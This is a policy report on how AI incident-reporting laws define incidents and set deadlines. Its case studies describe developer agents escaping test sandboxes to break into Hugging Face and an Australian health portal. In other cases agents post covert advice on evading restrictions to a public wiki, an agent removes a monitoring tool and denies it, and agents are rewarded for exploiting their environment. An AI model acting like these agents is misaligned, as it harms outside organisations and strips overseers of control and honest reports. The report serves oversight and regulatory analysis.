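According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

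Arnold and Llerena examined the state definition that month and doubted that it covered the breach. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply, and all of its conditions must be met at once. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may have simply used every means available, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exemption for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since a break-in with little damage is far less serious than 50 deaths.

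The lawyers mainly object that a company must answer these questions before it knows whether to report, even though the purpose of a report is to help answer them. Later evidence supports this objection. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. This finding bears directly on whether the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but it came out more than six weeks after the attack ended.

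Californian officials thought the breach fell below their threshold. GovAI sees this as evidence of a gap in the law, because the public learned of this and other recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own disclosures. Fischer and Presta go further, writing in November 2026 that no breakout so far had clearly met the state definition. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, according to the TechRadar article.

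OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity breaches were probably the deciding factor. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. The breach did not clearly produce any of the four outcomes listed in the Act, and Fischer and Presta consider the question open. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

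| Definition | Trigger | Binding? | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | Harm, including breaches of fundamental-rights law | Yes | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| State "critical safety incident" | Harm, or deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | In California now, in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Below the threshold, according to Californian officials |
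| US agencies' "SI control incident" | Uninstructed behaviour that defeats the operator's controls | No | Appears to fit, but the agencies wrote it three months later |

### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a more careful set of criteria would catch the incidents it should. They worked from the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. From AI regulation and older fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety they collected 27 possible criteria and kept eight, arranged as a flowchart:

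1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, for example for military use.
3. The incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control. Any of these leads to escalation at once, with or without harm.
4. Earlier incidents share its root cause, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. Harm has occurred in a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
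6. Containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

An incident is classified as "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for shared information or support; or "discard". The first two categories set a higher bar than a report to one regulator, so a discarded incident might still warrant a national report.

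The researchers ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, as in a tabletop exercise. They asked at which step each one would have triggered a response, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three went no further. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI plainly played a role. For example, a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure was escalated immediately.

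The causation step worked poorly when harm built up over many small interactions. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can tell whether one of them would have come to harm without a particular conversation. The step can also exclude relevant cases. According to one allegation, OpenAI's systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company did not alert the authorities. The researchers discarded this case because AI had not caused the shooting, but it would be highly relevant to a regulator checking how companies act on warnings.

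The severity step worked poorly for harms that the scale did not describe. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. This case and the mental-health case both scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. The scale had no good descriptions of distress or loss of dignity and no way to combine scores across categories. Both cases escalated anyway, after the researchers had pooled the individual events. Elsewhere in the paper they put the images at level 4 or 5 in aggregate, which is hard to reconcile with the level 3 scores. The result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement as much as on the criteria.

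The cross-border step failed because a harm that is constant in every country always meets the condition, so officials would have to escalate permanently or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator would then respond to an abnormal change in the rate of harm. Detecting that change is the same problem as detecting the rise in crash reports in the last section.

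Deciding which events must be reported requires agreed categories and continuous data, and neither exists yet. OpenAI measures risk factors for mental illness. Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. These measures only partly overlap, so their results cannot be added together.

The researchers also criticise thresholds that are hard to apply or that exclude too many harms. Before a developer can apply the EU's fundamental-rights clause, someone must work out every relevant obligation, what breaches it, and how the breach would show up in the developer's data. California's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage is easy to apply, but it excludes a breach that affects 10,000 users and psychologically harms some of them. The researchers prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which use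 moderate, measurable limits such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

The exercise covered only ten cases, and the same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. All ten were notable events, so the exercise does not show how many trivial incidents would meet the criteria.

### Near misses

Other industries have long treated near misses as a source of information. Under international rules, aviation authorities investigate them without assigning blame, and banking rules include them in risk management. Gomez and colleagues know of no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting rules to cover them.

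In the stress test, the near-miss step identified a case that a rating of actual harm alone would have missed. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses to prove its identity. The actual harm was rated level 2 or 3, but an attacker could have caused level 4 or 5 harm.

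Near misses also help a regulator detect problems sooner because they are more common than crashes. Suppose the fleet from the last section has ten near misses for every crash, and a fault doubles both. With the same reporting delays, a regulator that counts crashes waits an average of 5.4 months for an alarm, while one that counts near misses waits 1.7 months. This gain depends on the near misses having the same causes as the crashes and on the company applying the same standard every month, since a change in what its staff consider a near miss would look like a change in safety.

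It is difficult to decide which events involving AI agents count as near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an occurrence that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. If a firewall stops an agent from opening a forbidden connection, engineers may disagree about whether that was a near miss or just a control working as intended. A large company might log thousands of such attempts a day.

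To limit the number of reports, a rule could cover only near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems too, as Gomez and colleagues' flowchart does. Another option is to preserve the records without reporting every case. The agencies ask companies to keep rejected actions and tool calls when they investigate an incident. Extending that practice to near misses would let an investigator examine them later, but it would not help a regulator spot a trend.

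### Several systems at once

Most definitions assume that one system fails on one occasion. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for making this assumption. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

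The draft includes indirect causes, so it covers a chain that starts with one faulty system. It fits poorly when every system works as designed and the harm comes from their combination, because no provider has a malfunction to report. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on which systems are high-risk treat linked systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and Mondaq notes that this includes cooperating agents. This helps decide whether the rules apply, but not who should file the report when the parts belong to different companies.

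Deciding what to report is easier when there is a single operator. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI ran all of them, so one report could cover the event. It is harder when an attack is spread over many small steps. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how state-linked hackers split an operation into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, none of which would clearly count as a serious incident by itself. The EU's financial rules require firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues use the same idea in their flowchart.

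Some patterns would not show up even in pooled reports. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence, planted false stories where AI developers would collect them as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the operation, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that no amount of data-sharing among developers would have revealed it.

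### Models used only inside the company

Developers usually use their newest models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards to measure what the models can do. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research, and they want reporting laws to focus less on released products. GovAI recommends covering incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Incidents at any of these stages can harm outsiders. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

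Incidents that stay inside the company are the least likely to reach a regulator. In October 2026 The Vanguard USA, relaying a report by The Verge, described two cases that OpenAI had disclosed. A GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitoring tool from a user's code while programming and denied it when the user asked. Another agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. If the account is right, the Astra case comes closer to the state law's deception clause than the Hugging Face breach did, because the agent disabled monitoring and lied about it outside any test. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to argue from one deleted tool.

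For events like these, Arnold and Llerena prefer periodic reports, in which companies could combine incidents and leave out identifying details. They also warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessment, with no minimum requirements for that assessment, the company could avoid reporting by assessing less. Periodic reports delay notice of individual incidents, so the most severe events would still need separate, prompt reports.

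## Setting the deadline and deciding when it starts

A reporting deadline consists of a period and a starting point, and the starting point often matters more. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report, and New York will give them 72 hours, but in both states the period begins only when the company learns of the incident. A company that discovers an incident two months after it happens and reports it the next day would meet either deadline.

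### Four starting points

Lawmakers can start the clock when the event happens, or when the provider learns of it, suspects that its AI system helped to cause it, or has proof that it did. In an invented example, the law allows ten days to report. A hospital patient dies on 1 March after diagnostic software misreads a scan, and the hospital tells the software's provider about the death on 25 March. On 4 April the provider's engineers find the misread scan in their logs and suspect a link, and on 30 April they confirm it.

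| Clock starts at | Date | Report due | Days after the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 March | 11 March | 10 |
| Awareness | 25 March | 4 April | 34 |
| Suspicion of a link | 4 April | 14 April | 44 |
| Proof of a link | 30 April | 10 May | 70 |

If the deadline runs from the date of proof, a report that arrives 70 days after the death is on time. A regulator that checked only whether the company met the deadline would find nothing wrong.

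An event clock suits the regulator best, because every report would arrive within a known time of the incident and the regulator would know when it had all the reports for a given month. But it is hard on the company, which in the example would have broken the law two weeks before it heard of the death. That would give providers a reason to look for failures, but also to keep quiet about old ones, since reporting a failure discovered late would mean admitting a missed deadline.

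Most rules therefore start the deadline when the company becomes aware of an incident, which leaves open who in the company has to know, and how much. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched its old records for incidents by having AI flag material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. If such software flags a break-in on Monday and an engineer opens the file a week later, a lawyer could argue for either date. NHTSA's Standing General Order settles most such arguments in the regulator's favour by defining notice of a crash as information from any source and in any form, including news stories and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it.

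Starting the clock at suspicion or proof delays reports of the most puzzling failures longest, and those are the ones the regulator knows least about. A familiar fault takes an afternoon to confirm, but a new kind of failure may take months. If the clock starts at proof and nobody ever proves the cause, it never starts. In the earlier worked example, a faulty update doubles a fleet's crash rate from four a month to eight. If the company investigates every crash for two months before reporting it, the average wait for an alarm rises from 2.5 months to 4.3, and seven or eight more crashes happen in the meantime, even though every report could meet its deadline.

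A deadline that is meant to start at awareness can also end up starting at proof, depending on how the law defines the event. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system led to, directly or indirectly. A provider could argue that until it understands its system's part in a death, it is aware of a death but not of a serious incident. The American state laws leave more room for this argument, because a developer must judge whether a model's deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" before it has a critical safety incident to report. The company can spend weeks on that judgement before its 15-day or 72-hour deadline starts.

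### The deadlines

| Rule | Time allowed | Counted from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, before June 2025 | One or five days for most crashes | Notice of the crash | Replaced |
| Standing General Order, as amended in 2025 | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones involving automated driving | Notice of the crash | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Awareness of the serious incident | Probably from December 2027 |
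| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness of the model's involvement | Voluntary, for companies that signed it |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery of the incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determination that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |
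| OpenAI's own targets | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases | Not given in press accounts | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

A bill in the US Senate, S. 5601, would also set a 72-hour deadline. New York's starting point in the table comes from the description Governor Kathy Hochul's office gave when she signed the act in December 2025.

NHTSA has relaxed its deadline since Tesla sent in the late reports that led the regulator to investigate it. The original 2021 order required a first report on serious crashes within one day and an update on the tenth. The amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days. The four extra days hardly matter to a regulator that looks for patterns over months. NHTSA kept the more important rule, which is that the deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, even if the notice is unverified.

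Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case before the limit in the table. The limit keeps a provider from investigating indefinitely, provided it runs from awareness of the harm. In some cases it can run from the moment the deployer becomes aware, which in the hospital example would be 24 days earlier. The EU allows less time for a power cut than for a death, presumably because a failing grid can do more damage every hour, while it may take days to connect a death to software.

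The code of practice covers the kind of model behind most of 2026's incidents with AI agents, but the reporting deadline starts only for events that meet the code's definition of a reportable incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI signed the code, but that one of the company's best-known incidents, in which its agents filled a German wiki, fits neither the category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm.

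### OpenAI's voluntary targets

The wiki incident led OpenAI to set deadlines for itself. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the company's leaders had known of the incident for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" for reporting standards, and on 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

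Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the three tracks they sort cases into. OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they need little more work, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, go on a slow track with no timetable.

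The cases with no deadline are therefore the most likely to have harmed somebody else. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The two fixed targets also set when the public hears about an incident, so a company can meet them without telling the victim any sooner.

For cases inside the company, the targets would still be a large improvement. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could collect several cases into one report. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered the cases it published on 16 September. It had known of one since 9 August (38 days), another since 9 July (69 days), and at least three since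 25 May (114 days). Twelve business days are about two and a half weeks. OpenAI has also said it will publish before it finishes investigating or fixing a problem, which removes the most common reason for waiting.

The targets can't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. In October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model that failed to find a source for an answer uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. This appears to be one of the cases OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026, about seven months later.

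OpenAI warned that the six reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. A regulator therefore could not use them to tell whether it is becoming more common. They are more useful to other developers, who can check their own models for the same behaviour.

### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian health portal in June 2026 is the best-documented test of these deadlines, because the government released almost 100 pages of its e-mails and text messages. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model with fewer safeguards than its public products, and asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it then found a way into the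 Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. OpenAI's models also went further than the company had intended on the websites of three other Australian bodies.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from the released documents, in Australian time:

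| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI knew | 19 June, the break-in | 12 August, OpenAI's security team has recorded it | 54 |
| Before OpenAI gave notice | 12 August | 10 September, e-mail to Services Australia | 29 |
| Before the agency confirmed it | 10 September | 15 September | 5 |
| Before the prime minister's office knew | 15 September | 19 September | 4 |

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, which TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts from 18 June to 10 September. That count mixes Australian and Californian dates, and the interval is 83 days in either time zone. The model broke in at about four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI sent its e-mail on 10 September in Australia, which was 9 September in California. TechRadar dates the discovery to 11 August,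 which also fits the documents after allowing for the time difference, but OpenAI has said only "mid-August".

Most of these rules would probably not have covered the breach, because it injured nobody and happened in a country with no such law. The next table shows how each rule would have applied if it had covered the breach and the clock had started on 12 August.

| Time allowed | Where it applies | Notice due | Actual notice late by | Days from break-in to a last-minute notice |
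|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Old Standing General Order, some crashes | 13 August | 28 days | 55 |
| 2 days | EU, critical infrastructure | 14 August | 27 days | 56 |
| 72 hours | New York | 15 August | 26 days | 57 |
| 5 days | EU code, cybersecurity; current Standing General Order | 17 August | 24 days | 59 |
| 10 days | EU, deaths | 22 August | 19 days | 64 |
| 15 days | California; EU, other harm | 27 August | 14 days | 69 |

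OpenAI would have missed every deadline in the table, which range from one to 15 days, by two to four weeks. Even the one-day limit would have cut the total delay only from 83 days to 55, because OpenAI did not know about the break-in for the first 54. To get the report to Australia in June, OpenAI would have had to notice the break-in as it happened. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review.

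OpenAI might have met a 72-hour deadline that started when the company determined that an incident had occurred. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the company attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". If it had reached its conclusion on 9 September, the deadline would have been 12 September, two days after its e-mail of 10 September.

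It is fair to ask what OpenAI's 29 days of validation achieved, although it was going through 50 petabytes of old records and had several affected organisations to deal with. Services Australia first opened the e-mail on a Friday afternoon and confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The owner of a system can check it faster than an outsider because it has the server and its logs, so telling the owner early also speeds up validation. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. By OpenAI's description, anyone could have made the server carry out instructions through its public interface without an account or password.

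The way OpenAI gave notice also added to the delay. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organisations' products, OpenAI prefers to write to the vendor's security e-mail address. Its staff may have followed that routine, although in this case OpenAI's own model had just broken in through the flaw. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the agency then rated the incident's impact as "low". The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence service, on the afternoon of 15 September, and took the portal offline about half an hour later.

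A deadline for the company would not have shortened these last stages. A reporting regime needs one address that somebody watches around the clock, and probably also a deadline for the authority. In Australia, the agency that received the notice was also the victim of the breach, and the prime minister's office heard of it only nine days after the e-mail arrived.

### What Australia and Singapore asked for

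Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained Australia had heard nothing until 10 September, and said an inquiry would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. He called both the delay and the e-mail to a public mailbox unacceptable. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate. Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public după ce modele sale au spart* reports that critics want mandatory breach notification and heavier fines.

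OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Albanese welcomed the company's response as constructive. OpenAI is working with Australia on recommendations for formal reporting procedures. The government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the big AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised that the company would alert affected bodies in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" that it had identified an incident. He did not commit to a specific number of days and said that OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

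Singapore wants the deadline to run from when the company learns of an event, while OpenAI counts from when it is sure. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when it became sure. By its own account, OpenAI spent August and early September becoming confident about the Medicare breach, so it might have kept its promise to Singapore, read literally, and still sent the same e-mail on the same day. Lehane conceded that OpenAI should have been much faster. He also supported binding rules and said each government should choose its own deadline, within common standards.

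Countries like these have few rules of their own to apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included incident reporting, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

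These jurisdictions mostly rely on reporting rules that governments wrote for other purposes. The rules apply to the organisations they already covered, such as deployers, platforms and supervised firms, and seldom to the company that trained the model. An AI failure may therefore fall under a bank's or a platform's deadline, which starts to run when the bank or platform learns of the failure. This can work when a local company uses a foreign model and the model fails there. It would not have helped in the Medicare case, because no Australian organisation had deployed the model and the only company that knew about the breach was in San Francisco.

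### A short notice first, a full report later

Lehane said it is difficult to please everyone, because some governments want a deep analysis before a company comes to them and others want to know as soon as the company does. A staged report satisfies both, since the company sends a short first notice and then fuller reports as it establishes the facts.

Several of the rules already let companies add to a report after filing it. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete first report and complete it later, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more. The EU code goes furthest and calls for an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Deadlines of two to 15 days are reasonable for a first notice but far too short for a finished explanation. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, independent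 findings were still appearing more than six weeks after the attack.

Arnold and Llerena argue that only a small group of very severe incidents requires a rapid response from law enforcement and others. They argue that companies could report many other events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, on a more relaxed timetable, which would let them concentrate on containing the incident. Where even a quick report would interfere with containment, they suggest that the law require only a simple notice, with a thorough report after the company has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it.

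Their example suits their argument better than the Medicare case does. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so a slower report to a regulator would not have left Hugging Face worse off. In the Medicare case, Services Australia knew nothing. The better test is whether the people who can limit the damage already know about the incident. If they don't, they should be told immediately, even if a severity scale would rate the event as low. A regulator collecting cases to find a pattern can usually wait a few weeks for the details, as long as the first notice comes quickly enough to be counted.

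Quick notices will sometimes be wrong, but a regulator can estimate roughly how much error it can tolerate. In the fleet example, two-month investigations lengthen the wait for an alarm to 4.3 months. Suppose instead that the company reports every suspected crash at once, and that one notice a month is mistaken, on top of the usual four genuine ones. To keep false alarms rare, the regulator raises its threshold from nine reports a month to 11, and after the faulty update arrives it waits 3.4 months on average for an alarm. With four mistaken notices a month, as many as the genuine ones, the regulator needs a threshold of 15 and waits 4.4 months, about as long as it would for verified reports. Waiting for proof therefore brings an earlier alarm only if about half or more of the first notices in a normal month are wrong. The regulator can shorten the wait for quick notices further by removing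 those the company withdraws.

This calculation leaves out the other harms of error. A mistaken notice may frighten the public or take investigators away from a real case, and a company may worry that its first guess will be used against it in a lawsuit. Those are reasons to keep the first notice short and confidential. It could contain the date of the event, the date the company learned of it, the system and version, the organisations affected, and whether the problem is still going on, none of which requires a theory of the cause. The authority needs both dates to tell slow detection from slow filing.

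A month of checking doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 18 September, officials briefed their minister that there was no evidence of access to credentials and that the incident was "low impact". But OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, so the e-mail was apparently wrong on this point as well as late.

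## Making sure the provider notices the failure

A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a failure has no effect while nobody there has noticed it, as in the first 54 days of the Medicare break-in. The deadline can even favour a company that looks less carefully, because the company can't be late in reporting something it never found.

A provider may learn of a failure from telemetry, which is data that a product automatically sends to its maker, or from monitors that check an AI agent's actions. It may also hear from deployers, users or strangers, or search its stored logs afterwards. Each method costs money or intrudes on privacy, and each tends to miss particular kinds of failure.

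### The German wiki

DseWiki is a site for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit, though by 2026 almost nobody did. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports about ten edits in 20 years. That spring, agents working on timed web-research tasks for OpenAI began using it as a message board. OpenAI had intended them only to read the web, but they found a way to post, and they left one another answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

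Outside researchers later counted about 18,000 posts. Some accounts say the activity lasted six weeks and others two months, depending on the start date they use. According to Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May, began posting to DseWiki on 24 May and stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

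The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator spent six weeks of evenings deleting pages one by one. For five days in June, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. About half of the agents' user names alluded to OpenAI, but a volunteer clearing spam from an old website had little reason to take them seriously.

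Sydney Von Arx and three other AI safety researchers found the posts in late August, while looking for stray agents on the open web after the Hugging Face breach. They had asked an AI model which kinds of website an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to, and its list included old wikis. The moderator had already deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

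It is harder to establish when OpenAI knew. Reuters, which broke the story on 4 September, cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Other evidence points to June. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that internet addresses belonging to OpenAI appeared on the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just as the posting stopped. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

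| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 2 June | The moderator starts deleting "spam" | The moderator, but not whose agents they were |
| 21–22 June | Visits from OpenAI addresses; posting stops until a last flurry on 1–2 July | Probably someone at OpenAI |
| Some weeks before 4 September | Officials learn of the incident, according to Reuters' sources | OpenAI officials |
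| Late August | Researchers find the posts | Outside researchers |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | The public |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the incident | |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has a report | |

The June evidence is strong but circumstantial. The test may have ended on schedule, and an employee who looked at the wiki may not have told anyone senior. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its confirmation what it had known or when. Before the researchers published, the company told Reuters that the German activity had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

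If OpenAI had to report at all, whether it did so on time depends on when it became aware of the incident. Suppose the 15-day limit in the EU's code of practice applied. If OpenAI became aware on 22 June, it had until 7 July, only days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If it became aware in mid-August, it had until about the end of that month. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, which The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the one detail on which the AI Act's standard depends.

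Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Von Arx may be right, since publicity might have forced OpenAI to review how it confined its agents. But if OpenAI knew about the incident in June, it already had the information it needed for that review, and a confidential notice to Brussels would have added little.

Five days after the first story, Fortune (2026) reported that volunteers had found agents on 12 sites besides the wiki, with activity before and after the period the researchers first described. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own search. It had found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May, all from agents it believes were OpenAI's (Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents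 Edited Its Wikis* (2026)). The number of known incidents rose sharply in September and October, mostly because more people were looking.

### Monitors that read an agent's actions

A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's commands, messages and written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks wrong. Some of OpenAI's systems raised alarms before the Hugging Face breach. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, lists what OpenAI and the outside investigators had disclosed in a letter to the company's chief executive. Agents first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May, and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI let the tests continue each time. Less than a week after the second alert, the agents began attacking Hugging Face.

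These alerts arrived in time, but staff seem to have treated each one as a technical fault. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), when the agents' activity caused an internal system outage, security staff investigated, closed the hole and let the tests resume. The agents then found other ways out. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

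Training scores can also hide such behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for it (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)), so anyone who followed only the scores would have counted those cases as successes.

OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes stricter isolation and continuous inspection of what the models write. OpenAI also says it replayed the events of July through its stronger monitors and found that they would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

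If the account is right, staff would have had more than a day to stop the attack. But OpenAI strengthened the monitors after studying this breach, so it would have been surprising if the monitors had missed it. A single success is also weak evidence about the next case. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching one case out of one is compatible with a monitor that catches only 5% of cases. To support a claim of 90%, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent cases, because a monitor with a 90% catch rate would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047).

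The replay also leaves out what people do with an alert. OpenAI had two alerts in June and July, the first about two weeks before the attack, and carried on testing.

A better test would use incidents that played no part in designing the monitors. OpenAI has a supply of these, since it has been finding old incidents in its records for months. It could run them all through the new monitors and publish the share flagged and the number of false alarms on ordinary sessions. Staff could also stage breakouts without telling the people on duty, which would test the human response too.

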